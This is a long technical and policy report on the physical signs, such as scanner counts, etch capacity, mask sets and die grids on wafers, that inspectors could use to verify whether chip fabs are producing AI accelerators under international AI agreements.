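# Physically observable indicators that a chip factory line is making AI accelerators

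## What an AI accelerator is made of, and what inspectors would need to know

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the calculations for AI models in data centres. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Very few factories can make the parts, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would send inspectors to those factories. But the same factories also make processors for phones, laptops and network switches, on the same machines. To tell whether a production line has switched to accelerators, inspectors would need indicators, meaning physical signs at a site that they can see, count or measure and that help show what it makes. They would also need to know each indicator's look-alikes, the other products that give the same sign.

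An accelerator usually contains two kinds of silicon. One or more large logic dies (a die is a single rectangular chip) do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of HBM, and its later B300 has 288 GB. The logic and memory are made in different factories, often in different countries, and are assembled together only near the end of production.

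### From blank wafer to finished package

A logic die begins as part of a blank silicon wafer 300 mm across. A fab, which is a factory that makes chips, feeds wafers into a line, a set of tools that carries them through one manufacturing process. Engineers measure a line's capacity in wafer starts per month. One machine coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist, and a scanner shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, the mask, to print one layer of the design. Etching tools cut that pattern into the material below, and deposition tools lay down a new film of metal or insulator. The wafer repeats this cycle dozens of times, building up transistors at the bottom and wiring on top. A phone processor made on the same process goes through the same kinds of tools in much the same order, but with a different pattern.

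Current accelerators use the 5 nm, 4 nm and 3 nm process nodes, which are names of manufacturing generations, not measured lengths. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes nearly all of their dies. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) lists Fab 18 in southern Taiwan as the main 3 nm site and puts TSMC's 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. For 2 nm, the next node, the market researcher TrendForce lists several fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, with demand from both phones and AI. A single wafer may be processed in more than one building, because TSMC has been moving certain process layers to other fabs to free up 3 nm capacity, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026).

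Probes touch the contacts on each die to test whether it works, and then a saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the working notes of a research group that estimates chip output, estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies pass at advanced nodes, with lower rates for larger dies. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer yields only dozens of working ones. The testing and cutting may happen at the fab, at the packaging plant or at a contractor between the two.

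South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on their own memory lines, stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically. Because HBM is joined to the processor only in a later packaging step, the United States could restrict HBM exports to China separately from processors, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains.

Logic dies and HBM stacks come together in advanced packaging, where machines set them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS and runs it in its own packaging plants, but it has also outsourced work. Chiam and colleagues name ASE/SPIL and Amkor as the contractors, and report that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200 accelerators bound for China. After a final test, the package goes to a company that builds servers.

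Timing matters when matching what one site ships with what another receives. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for wafer test and cutting, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final test. The HBM has to be on hand before packaging begins. A change of product at a logic fab would therefore show up at the packaging plant only some weeks after the new wafers had finished the whole line.

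### Who wants fab inspections, and for what

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early paper proposing that inspectors find out how many chips a site makes and of what kind. One sign it names is the presence of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which the newest chips require. Floor area and the number of lithography machines are also signs, because they limit output. Inspectors might also take sample chips partway through production to check that the maker has built in whatever control mechanisms an agreement requires. The paper anticipates that a country might hide manufacturing capability, but these signs would mostly not reveal that a country had declared a fab honestly and then changed what it makes there.

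In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors use visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production or distribution. The paper was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so the job seems manageable, but they do not describe what to look for in the camera footage.

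In another MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest that inspections could also limit a fab to a maximum number of chips or to authorised designs. They rate the technology for inspections as "medium", meaning that it still needs significant effort, and the technology for verifying that a fab has shut down as "high". That ordering seems right, because satellite images and electricity use can reveal that a fab is idle but not whether a busy fab is making the wrong product.

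The fullest legal text is MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its Article VI starts monitoring at fabrication and covers logic, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. Production must stop at any plant where monitoring is not feasible, and the treaty's governing council may cap yearly output. The definitions and monitoring methods are left to an annex that does not yet exist. One clause depends heavily on that annex because it releases a plant from monitoring once the plant has converted to other products under satisfactory oversight, and someone would then have to notice if it converted back. The paper's fallback option, a ban on all new AI chips, would by its own account still require checks that fabs make only non-AI chips.

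Their commentary gives two views of how hard it is to identify an AI chip. They acknowledge that a chip's outward characteristics do not readily reveal its function, unlike the missiles covered by a 1987 US–Soviet treaty, under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to carry one. A few paragraphs later they call AI chips and phone chips "easily differentiated", because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply circuits. Both views can be true because they describe different objects. A finished package with its HBM attached is easy to recognise, but a half-processed wafer on a logic line has no HBM, and its matrix-multiply circuits are microscopic patterns that the owner does not want strangers to photograph.

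Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found fab inspections in three and production tracking in six. Related papers address other questions. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examine whether a chip's hardware can be trusted after it is designed and made. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes inferring chip performance from designs or by taking finished chips apart. In December 2025, Brewer and Barnett (2025), in *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, offered "detailed technical guidance" on monitoring AI chip production as a project for a new fellow, so even a group invested in an AI treaty regarded that guidance as work still to be done.

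### Three questions and four tests

Some of the vagueness comes from running three questions together: can the line make accelerators, is it making them, and how many?

The installed tools mostly determine whether a line can make AI accelerators, and a line that already makes 3 nm phone processors almost certainly can. Chiam and colleagues treat the switch from phone chips to accelerators as a change in who gets the wafers. They calculate that if TSMC gave accelerators a quarter of the roughly 437,000 wafers a year that phones take at 3 nm, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, provided that memory and packaging kept up.

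Inspectors would find it harder to determine whether a line is making accelerators now, but enforcing a ban or a list of authorised designs depends on knowing this. The answer can change with the next batch of wafers, so a finding from last year's visit is of little use.

To check a production cap, inspectors would also need to know the number of wafer starts, the number of dies per wafer and the share of dies that work. Sales figures are a poor substitute for counts at the factory. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which had already used up wafers, memory and packaging but had not yet appeared as sales.

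Whichever question an indicator addresses, four tests decide how useful it is.

- Does every accelerator line show it? If a line can make accelerators without giving the sign, its absence reassures nobody.
- Do other lines lack it? EUV machines do badly here, since phone processors at 3 nm need them too.
- Can inspectors measure it without exposing trade secrets? Chipmakers guard even coarse numbers. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders piece it together from analysts' reports.
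- Is it hard to alter? An operator who knows what inspectors measure can try to change the measurement without changing the product. Some signs drift with no bad intent at all: when TSMC moves process layers between fabs, tool use in both buildings changes while the products stay the same.

Ideally, one indicator would pass all four tests. More often, inspectors will have to combine several that each fail at least one. To do that, they need a rough estimate, made before the inspection, of how common accelerators are on such lines.

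### How much of each input goes to accelerators

Epoch AI estimated that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM supply by value in 2025. They used only about 12 percent of wafers at the 3 to 5 nm nodes. Chips for phones, PCs and networking used much of the rest.

Epoch AI has since revised these numbers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) gives a logic share of about 11 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and a CoWoS share of roughly 80 to 85 percent once TSMC had added capacity. Its *Methodology* gives about 10 percent of logic, 87 percent of CoWoS and 90 percent of HBM for 2025. The estimated logic share fell from 12 to 10 percent mostly because the denominator grew. The older estimate divided by 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, from a window that began in September 2024, while the newer quarterly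 figures for calendar 2025 add up to about 3.8 million. In both cases the four designers account for about 400,000 wafers.

Epoch AI's figures are estimates that rest partly on other estimates. The group infers chip numbers from company revenue, takes die sizes and yields from public specifications and analysts, and interpolates linearly between year-end reports of CoWoS capacity. The annual totals agree fairly well with outside figures from JP Morgan and others, and the group trusts them more than its figures for any single quarter. The larger limit for a treaty is that the explorer leaves out Huawei and Cambricon, along with Meta, Microsoft and several smaller designers. A Chinese fab is an obvious candidate for dispute under any US–China agreement, and Epoch AI's shares provide no starting probability that such a fab is making AI accelerators.

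These figures also go out of date quickly. Chiam and colleagues expect AI-related chips to take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and model 86 percent for 2027, as Nvidia and Amazon move their accelerators to that node. Their count includes the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI servers, so the share for accelerator dies alone is smaller. Still, the 12 percent figure is for all advanced logic in 2025 and is surely too low for a 3 nm line now.

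### How far one sign should move an inspector

Suppose an inspector uses the 2025 figure and starts from a 12 percent chance that a given line makes AI dies. This treats a share of wafers as a share of lines, which is a simplification because a line often runs several products at once. Of 1,000 such lines, 120 would make AI dies and 880 would not.

If a sign appears on 90 percent of lines regardless of what they make, it appears on 108 of the AI lines and 792 of the others. The chance that a line with the sign makes AI dies is then 108 out of 900, which is still 12 percent. The inspector has learned nothing from the sign, even though 90 percent of AI lines have it.

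A sign that 90 percent of AI lines show and only 5 percent of others do would appear on 108 AI lines and 44 others. Seeing it raises the chance that a line is making AI accelerators to 108 out of 152, or about 71 percent. That is a strong reason to look closer but a weak basis for an accusation, since nearly three in ten of the lines with the sign are making something else. The sign's absence leaves less doubt. Only 12 AI lines lack it, against 836 others, so the chance drops to about 1.4 percent.

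The 90 and 5 percent are made-up numbers, but varying them shows where effort should go. If every AI line showed the sign, instead of nine in ten, the 71 percent would rise only to 73. If 20 percent of other lines showed it, instead of 5, the figure would fall to 38 percent. An inspector who finds the sign should therefore worry far more about other lines that also show it than about the few AI lines that don't.

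The starting probability matters as much. If it were 60 percent, the same sign would raise it to about 96 percent. At a CoWoS plant, accelerators are the likely product before anyone measures anything, because the four designers used some 87 percent of capacity in 2025. The useful signs there are those that show how many accelerators the plant makes.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the 71 percent to about 98 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Electricity and water use both rise when a fab starts more wafers, so a rise in both is little more than one piece of evidence. These calculations also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Once an operator knows the sign and can suppress it, the 90 percent figure falls, and the absence of the sign becomes weaker evidence that a line is not making accelerators.

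## The tools on the factory floor: lithography, etching and deposition

The machines in a fab are the hardest sign to hide from an inspector. One EUV scanner costs more than $200 million, and an older immersion DUV scanner nearly $90 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). An operator could not remove one from the cleanroom the night before a visit. Inspectors can use a list of installed tools to work out roughly which process a line runs and how many wafers it could handle, but finding out whose chips are on the wafers is much harder.

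### How the process node sets the mix of tools

Engineers describe how fine a layer is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. A DUV scanner prints with 193 nm light, and the immersion version puts a film of pure water under the lens to focus the light more finely. One exposure can print lines as close as about 80 nm apart. The lowest wiring layers of an advanced chip have lines 30 to 40 nm apart, so the fab needs either shorter-wavelength light or a way to multiply the lines it can print.

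Multiple patterning adds deposition and etch steps. In self-aligned double patterning, the fab prints and etches a set of temporary lines, deposits a thin film over them, etches the film away everywhere except on the side walls, and removes the temporary lines. Each line leaves two walls, which halves the pitch, and a last etch transfers the pattern into the wafer. Quadruple patterning uses the walls as temporary lines for a second round, which divides the original pitch by four. In this simplified flow, double patterning takes one film and four etches, and quadruple patterning takes two films and seven etches. Further exposures then cut the lines to length.

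For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor and found that its transistor fins, thin upright ridges of silicon, stand about 32 nm apart. That spacing fits a pattern that the manufacturer printed at 128 nm and divided by four.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a scanner can print fine lines in one exposure, followed by an etch or two. Below a pitch of about 30 nm, according to the Belgian research institute imec, even EUV needs several rounds of patterning for one layer. AnandTech's *TSMC*, a 2020 report on the company's EUV fleet, gives the rule of thumb that one EUV layer replaces three or four DUV layers. In imec's modelling, EUV lowered the emissions from making a 7 nm wafer because it removed so many patterning steps (Clarke, *IMEC's 'virtual fab' models climate impact of chipmaking processes*). Two fabs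 that make equally fine chips can therefore have quite different floors, one with EUV scanners and the other with more DUV scanners and many more etching and deposition chambers.

The number of EUV layers has risen with each node. TSMC's first 7 nm process had none. Its N7+ version had up to 4 and its 5 nm process up to 14, according to van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*. ASML's chief executive expected more than 20 at 3 nm, and SemiAnalysis put TSMC's first 3 nm process at about 25. Samsung's 3 nm process has 20, and TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) cites a Korean report that its 2 nm process will have a number in the high 20s. DUV scanners still print the coarser layers at all these nodes.

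These counts come from investor calls and the trade press, and published figures for 3 nm differ by a quarter. An inspector should get the actual count from the operator's process recipe, because every output estimate below depends on it.

### What the newest processes add

Most advanced chips of the past decade use fin transistors. Fabs have moved to gate-all-around transistors at 2 nm, and Samsung did so at 3 nm. In these transistors, the gate wraps around a stack of thin silicon sheets. To build the stack, a fab grows alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium by epitaxy, a kind of deposition in which each new film continues the crystal structure of the layer below. It later removes the silicon-germanium from between the sheets with an etch that cuts sideways and leaves the silicon in place.

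Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, call the chamber for this sideways etch essential to 2 nm transistors. Epitaxy tools are weaker evidence, since fin processes use them too. Patel and colleagues also reported that Lam, a US toolmaker, could not ship the etch chamber to China from its American factories but could legally sell it from its plant in Malaysia if no US persons took part. Export records from one country would therefore not have reliably shown which tools a Chinese fab owned.

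Another change is to move the power lines to the back of the wafer, whereas conventional chips carry power and signals through the same front-side wiring. This frees space at the front, but the fab must then bond the finished front to a second wafer for support, thin the original wafer almost down to the transistors, align new patterns on the back with structures on the front, and lay metal on the back. Bonding and thinning machines in a logic fab are therefore a fair sign of this type of process.

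Both changes are in production in late 2026, and neither is used mainly for AI chips. TSMC's 2 nm customers include phone makers as well as accelerator designers, and Ahmad and Wagner describe AMD's MI450X accelerator as having a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one. Intel's 18A process puts power lines on the back of the wafer, and Panther Lake, the chip shipping on it, is a PC processor.

TSMC's A16 process could make bonding tools more informative. TSMC announced A16 in 2024, for production in 2026, and recommended it for high-performance computing chips with dense power wiring. If such chips make up most of A16's output, back-side tools in a TSMC fab would suggest that it makes server chips, though not specifically accelerators. Flash memory and camera sensor makers also bond wafers, and Huawei plans to bond logic dies face to face in its future phone processors.

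### From a scanner count to a ceiling on output

Lithography gives inspectors their best handle on volume, because scanners are few, expensive and well documented. The sum is short:

scanners needed = wafer starts per month × EUV layers per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner per month

For the last term, *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML slides, rates the NXE:3600D scanner at 160 wafers an hour, or about 115,000 exposures in 30 days of nonstop running. The best week that any single machine had achieved by mid-2022 averaged just over 2,900 wafers a day, or about 87,000 a month, which is three quarters of the rating. At that rate, a line with 25,000 wafer starts a month and 20 EUV layers, which makes 500,000 exposures a month, needs six scanners (500,000 ÷ 87,000 = 5.7).

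Most scanners run well below the record. Of the roughly 180 current-generation scanners that ASML had shipped by the end of 2022, only 51 exposed more than half a million wafers that year, which is about 42,000 a month. At that rate, the same line needs 12 scanners.

TSMC's total fleet suggests an even lower average. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company has around 200 EUV machines. If TSMC made all 3.8 million wafers that Epoch AI's figures give for the 3 to 5 nm nodes in 2025, with 14 to 20 EUV layers each, the average machine would have exposed only 22,000 to 32,000 wafers a month. A single busy fab should do better, because some of those machines do research, serve other nodes or had only just arrived, but this average is far below 87,000.

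An inspector would run the sum backwards, multiplying the scanners on the floor by exposures per month and dividing by the layer count. The number of wafer starts that one scanner can support falls steeply with the node:

| Process | EUV layers | Wafer starts per scanner per month at the record pace | At 500,000 exposures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | 4 | 21,800 | 10,400 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 14 | 6,200 | 3,000 |
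| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | 4,400 | 2,100 |
| TSMC 3 nm, first version | 25 | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| Samsung 2 nm | 28 (assumed) | 3,100 | 1,500 |

A fab that declares 25,000 wafer starts a month at 20 layers and has 12 scanners may be honest and running them at an ordinary pace. At the record pace, though, those scanners could process about 52,000 wafers a month, so the fab could be hiding about 27,000, more than it declares. Inspectors can't tell which is true from the tool count alone. The scanners' exposure logs would narrow the range considerably if inspectors could trust them.

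The ceiling on output also rises as existing machines get faster. The first NXE:3800E scanners could process more than 195 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, and an upgrade to 220 was to follow, a gain of up to 13 percent. TSMC said in 2024 that it had doubled the daily wafer output of each EUV tool. Inspectors would have to record each machine's model and upgrades as well as the number of machines, and recalculate the ceiling every year or so.

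Other tools also limit output. A fab with scanners for 50,000 wafers but etching chambers for 30,000 can finish only 30,000, so the inspector should work out the maximum output for each type of tool and take the lowest.

If a line has more immersion scanners than its declared output needs, that is a reason to ask what the extra ones are for. For example, a line might declare 40,000 wafer starts a month at 28 nm, a mature node common in cars and appliances. At an assumed 10 immersion exposures per wafer, it needs 400,000 exposures a month. AnandTech gives 275 wafers an hour for the latest DUV scanners, so at three quarters of that rate one machine makes about 150,000 exposures a month, and the line needs three machines. If the inspector finds ten, the other seven could make about a million exposures a month, enough for 35,000 wafers at 7 nm if each needs 30 immersion exposures, also an assumed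 figure.

Spare scanners can have innocent explanations, especially in China. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Chinese chipmakers stockpiled ASML's DUV machines before export restrictions took effect. Patel and colleagues add that Chinese fabs often install a domestic tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, which doubles the tools without doubling the output.

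A surplus of EUV scanners suggests that the factory is making undeclared wafers or using a finer node than it declared. A surplus of etching and deposition chambers alongside an ordinary number of scanners suggests multiple patterning, but it would also fit a flash memory line, which builds its cells by stacking films and etching deep holes through them.

### Accelerators made without EUV

Wasil and colleagues listed EUV machines among the signs of an advanced fab. TSMC uses EUV for the accelerators it makes at 5 nm and below, but not all AI accelerators require it. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was made on TSMC's first 7 nm process, which used only DUV.

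Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has made Huawei's Ascend accelerators with immersion DUV machines, which can produce chips down to 7 nm with multiple patterning. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Huawei had already run tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main compute die on SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes, the second and third generations of its 7 nm class.

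Ahmad and Wagner's teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, shows how far SMIC has pushed the method. The chip is made on SMIC's N+3 process. Its finest wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, which is too tight for double patterning, and the line widths alternate as they would with quadruple patterning. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. The patterning steps are inferred from microscope images of the finished lines, but the inference is strong because SMIC has no EUV. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), from the rival teardown firm TechInsights, also identified the chip's process as N+3.

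By the AnandTech rule, a 7 nm line that uses only DUV must add 12 to 16 exposures per wafer to replace four EUV layers. At 25,000 wafer starts, it needs two or three extra immersion scanners in place of one or two EUV machines, a difference that an inspector could easily miss. The number of etching steps increases more. In the simplified flow above, each wafer goes through seven etches for a quadruple-patterned layer, compared with one or two for an EUV layer.

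The extra etching and deposition tools are also getting harder to trace from abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese firms' share of the dry-etch market rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024. Nobody outside China has to approve these firms' sales, so an inspector would have to count the machines in person.

A Chinese fab without EUV scanners may still be making AI accelerators. Immersion scanners alone are weak evidence that it is, because the same machines print 28 nm chips for cars. A stronger sign would be immersion scanners together with far more etching and deposition capacity than the declared node needs.

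The starting probability that a line makes accelerators is probably also higher in China. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes AI chip designers queuing for a limited number of wafers. Accelerators could well take a larger share of a Chinese 7 nm line than the 12 percent that Epoch AI estimated for advanced logic worldwide, although the same lines also make Huawei's phone processors. More than one company may soon run such lines, since Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction.

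### China's own scanners and its route to 5 nm

If a Chinese fab installed working EUV scanners, observers would have to interpret the tool list differently, but that looks years away. Reuters reported in late 2025 that a state-backed project had finished a prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light but, according to TrendForce's September 2026 summary, had not yet produced a working chip.

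In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source, the part of the scanner that generates the EUV light. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, gives its output as 15 watts. ASML had reported more than 500 watts in tests three years earlier. The startup promises a commercial product within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Analysts at the bank UBS share that doubt.

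The AI Futures Project reached a similar date from ASML's history. Commercial EUV took 23 years, from an industry consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Counting 23 years from the start of China's effort, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 to 2044. Treating the Chinese prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. The forecast rests on a single precedent, and the AI Futures Project notes that Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked and have lavish state funding. Still, an agreement signed in the next few years could reasonably focus on immersion DUV in China and treat EUV there as a later problem.

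Domestic immersion scanners are arriving sooner. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making them, and the plan is for about five machines this year and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial 7 nm production on Chinese scanners in the mid-2030s. The report and the forecast can both be right, since building a scanner is easier than running it reliably at 7 nm.

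Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC, and that the flagship machine contains Zeiss lenses meant only for ASML. Inspectors will not find a domestic scanner in ASML's sales records, and they have no past data on how many wafers it processes per day to use in the ceiling calculation.

SMIC is increasing density without waiting for new scanners. Its N+3 process is closer in density to 6 nm than to 5 nm, and Ahmad and Wagner outline a possible successor, which they call N+4. Its shorter circuit cells would need a pitch of about 35 nm in one wiring layer and perhaps 36 nm in another, so both layers would move from double to quadruple patterning. They estimate a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, but at a higher cost and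 with less margin for error. A further step might put power contacts on the back of the wafer. An inspector who saw SMIC's etching and deposition capacity grow faster than its wafer starts, or saw bonding and thinning machines arrive, would have reason to suspect work of this kind.

### Where one fab ends and the next begins

All these sums depend on the inspector knowing which tools belong to the line. At SMIC, Patel and colleagues found two fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed overhead track that automatically carries wafers between them. They argue that the two fabs form one continuous cleanroom for production purposes, but US export rules treated them as separate. One building was on the Entity List, the US register of restricted companies, because of its advanced logic work. The other could import advanced tools because it declared only older processes. Patel and colleagues inferred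 from the layout that the buildings shared tools, which seems reasonable, since a company has little reason to build such a track between two lines that never exchange wafers.

A track that carries wafers between two buildings can greatly raise the ceiling on their combined output. Suppose one building has enough scanners for 30,000 wafers a month but enough etching chambers for only 10,000, and its neighbour has the reverse. An inspector who assessed them separately would count 10,000 wafers a month for each, or 20,000 in total. With the track, they can finish 40,000.

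Patel and colleagues also worry about less obvious connections between fabs. Pengjin, which is not on the Entity List, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic, and they tie both companies to Huawei's network of fabs. Tools can also go to a warehouse first and into any fab later. The tool list from the first visit should therefore come with a site plan marking tracks, tunnels and neighbours. A shared track doesn't prove bad intent, though, since TSMC also moves wafers between its own fabs.

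### The same tools make phone chips

A fab sells the same process to many customers. SMIC has used its N+2 process to make both the Kirin 9000S phone processor and the Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC lists smartphones, solid-state drives, networking and gaming among the uses of N6, and describes N7 and N6 as widely adopted in high-performance computing.

EUV scanners alone don't show that a factory is making AI accelerators, because memory makers use them too, and a memory maker with a dozen is not unusual. ASML sells the *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* for making both 2 nm logic and leading-edge DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. DRAM needed about five EUV exposures in 2025 and will need seven to ten by 2030, according to van Gerven (2024) in *ASML Investor Day takeaways*.

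An inspector could not tell from extra deposition work whether a line was making accelerators or chips for expensive phones. Designers choose how many upper wiring layers a chip has, and a large accelerator may well need more of them because it has a lot of power and data to move. That would mean more deposition and polishing per wafer. But Ahmad and Wagner found that phone chips already vary widely in their wiring. Huawei's Kirin 9030 keeps fine wiring up to its eleventh layer, while a budget MediaTek processor made on a comparable process has switched to coarse wiring by its ninth.

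Tools found on every 3 nm line don't help an inspector tell which of those lines make AI accelerators. Tool lists are more useful for ruling fabs out. A fab without immersion DUV scanners, which expose wafers through a film of water, cannot print 7 nm dies in useful volume, however many etching chambers it has. Inspectors could drop such a fab from their list after one visit, as long as its wafers aren't sent to a building with better scanners.

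## Masks and the pattern on the wafer

A fab can switch a 3 nm line from phone processors to accelerators without moving any tools, but it has to change the masks. The masks are the first physical objects in the fab that hold the design. After a few layers, the design is also visible on the wafer as a grid of rectangles, each containing one die. An inspector can measure these rectangles.

Design software companies could notice a chip design before its masks are made. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests enlisting Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, whose programs most chip designers use, along with the fabs, which give each designer a kit of files for the manufacturing process. A state with its own design software could avoid that check, but it would still need masks.

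### A new mask set for every design

Each mask is about 152 mm square and holds its layer's pattern at four times the printed size. Light passes through a DUV mask and reflects off an EUV mask. Outside estimates put TSMC's 16 nm process at about 60 masks, its first 7 nm process at 87 and its 5 nm process at 81. Without EUV, the 5 nm process would have needed about 115.

Foundries do not publish the price of a mask set. Figures circulating in the industry are roughly $2 million at 28 nm, $10 million at 7 nm, $20 million at 5 nm and $30 million or more at 3 nm, and any of these could be off by a third. A $20 million set adds $20,000 to the cost of each wafer in a run of 1,000, about as much as TSMC charges to process one, but only $400 in a run of 50,000. Companies therefore buy an advanced set only for a chip they expect to sell in quantity. A decoy set ordered to confuse inspectors would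 be expensive, though a government might pay for it.

Fabs already track their masks closely. Each mask sits in a sealed pod in an automated store, and the scanner reads its identity code before using it. An inspector could list the codes, tag the pods and ask for a short declaration whenever a new set arrives, without looking at any patterns. The owner would still be disclosing how many products are coming and roughly when.

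Every new chip needs a mask set, not just AI accelerators. TSMC reported making nearly 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers in 2024, most of them on older processes, so new sets arrive at a large foundry all the time. New masks don't always mean a new product, either. A designer fixing a fault may replace only a few wiring masks, a fab orders copies of masks that get dirty or damaged, and several customers may share one set to make cheap prototypes. A new mask set is a more useful sign at a plant with few products. If the operator has declared three designs for a line and a fourth set arrives, an inspector can ask about it that day.

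I expect inspectors to learn more from the absence of new masks, because a line cannot start on a new accelerator without them. They would also have to inventory old sets, because a fab that made accelerators two years ago may still have the masks in storage. A set can also arrive from another site in a few boxes.

Extra copies of a mask are weak evidence of production volume. In the ordinary year assumed earlier, an EUV scanner makes about 42,000 exposures a month, so one copy of a mask is enough for about that many wafers. A fab printing 80,000 wafers of one design a month needs at least two copies of each of that design's EUV masks. Many fabs keep a backup, so two copies alone don't prove high volume, but four copies of each mask for one design and one copy for every other design would show which product dominates the line.

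### How die size shows on the wafer

A scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. This rectangle, called the exposure field, can be at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². Several small dies fit in one field. For example, six 10 × 10 mm phone processors would fit, so their mask repeats the same pattern six times. Nvidia's H100 die is 814 mm², or 95 percent of the field, so its mask has only one copy of the pattern. Someone with access to the masks could see this difference from arm's length.

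On the wafer, narrow blank lanes separate the dies so that a saw can later cut between them. An inspector who measures the spacing of the lanes has the die area A, and a standard approximation then gives the number of whole dies on a wafer of radius r:

N ≈ πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off. For a 300 mm wafer (r = 150 mm), the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies, for the H100, and 706.9 − 66.6, or about 640 dies, for a 100 mm² phone processor.

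Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, Rubin, has two compute dies, each close to the largest area one exposure can print. Assuming each die measures 800 mm², a wafer holds 64 of them, enough for 32 accelerators before losses to defects. The table applies the formula to some other products, rounding down.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 814 | 63 | AI accelerator |
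| Nvidia Rubin, one of two compute dies | 800 (assumed) | 64 | AI accelerator |
| Intel Emerald Rapids, one of two dies | about 763 | 68 | Server processor |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 750 | 69 | Gaming graphics card |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 665 | 80 | AI accelerator |
| AMD MI300X, one of eight compute dies | about 115 | 552 | AI accelerator |
| Typical phone processor | 100 | 640 | Phone |

The formula ignores the lanes, the unusable rim of the wafer and the shape of the die, so real counts differ by a few, which hardly matters when distinguishing 63 from 640.

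Wafers spend nearly all their time inside closed carriers or tools, so an inspector walking the aisles would not see the grid. The fab would have to bring randomly sampled wafers to a viewing station. The camera there can have a deliberately low resolution of 0.1 mm per pixel, at which 3,000 pixels span the wafer and the picture would show the repeating grid but blur every circuit into grey.

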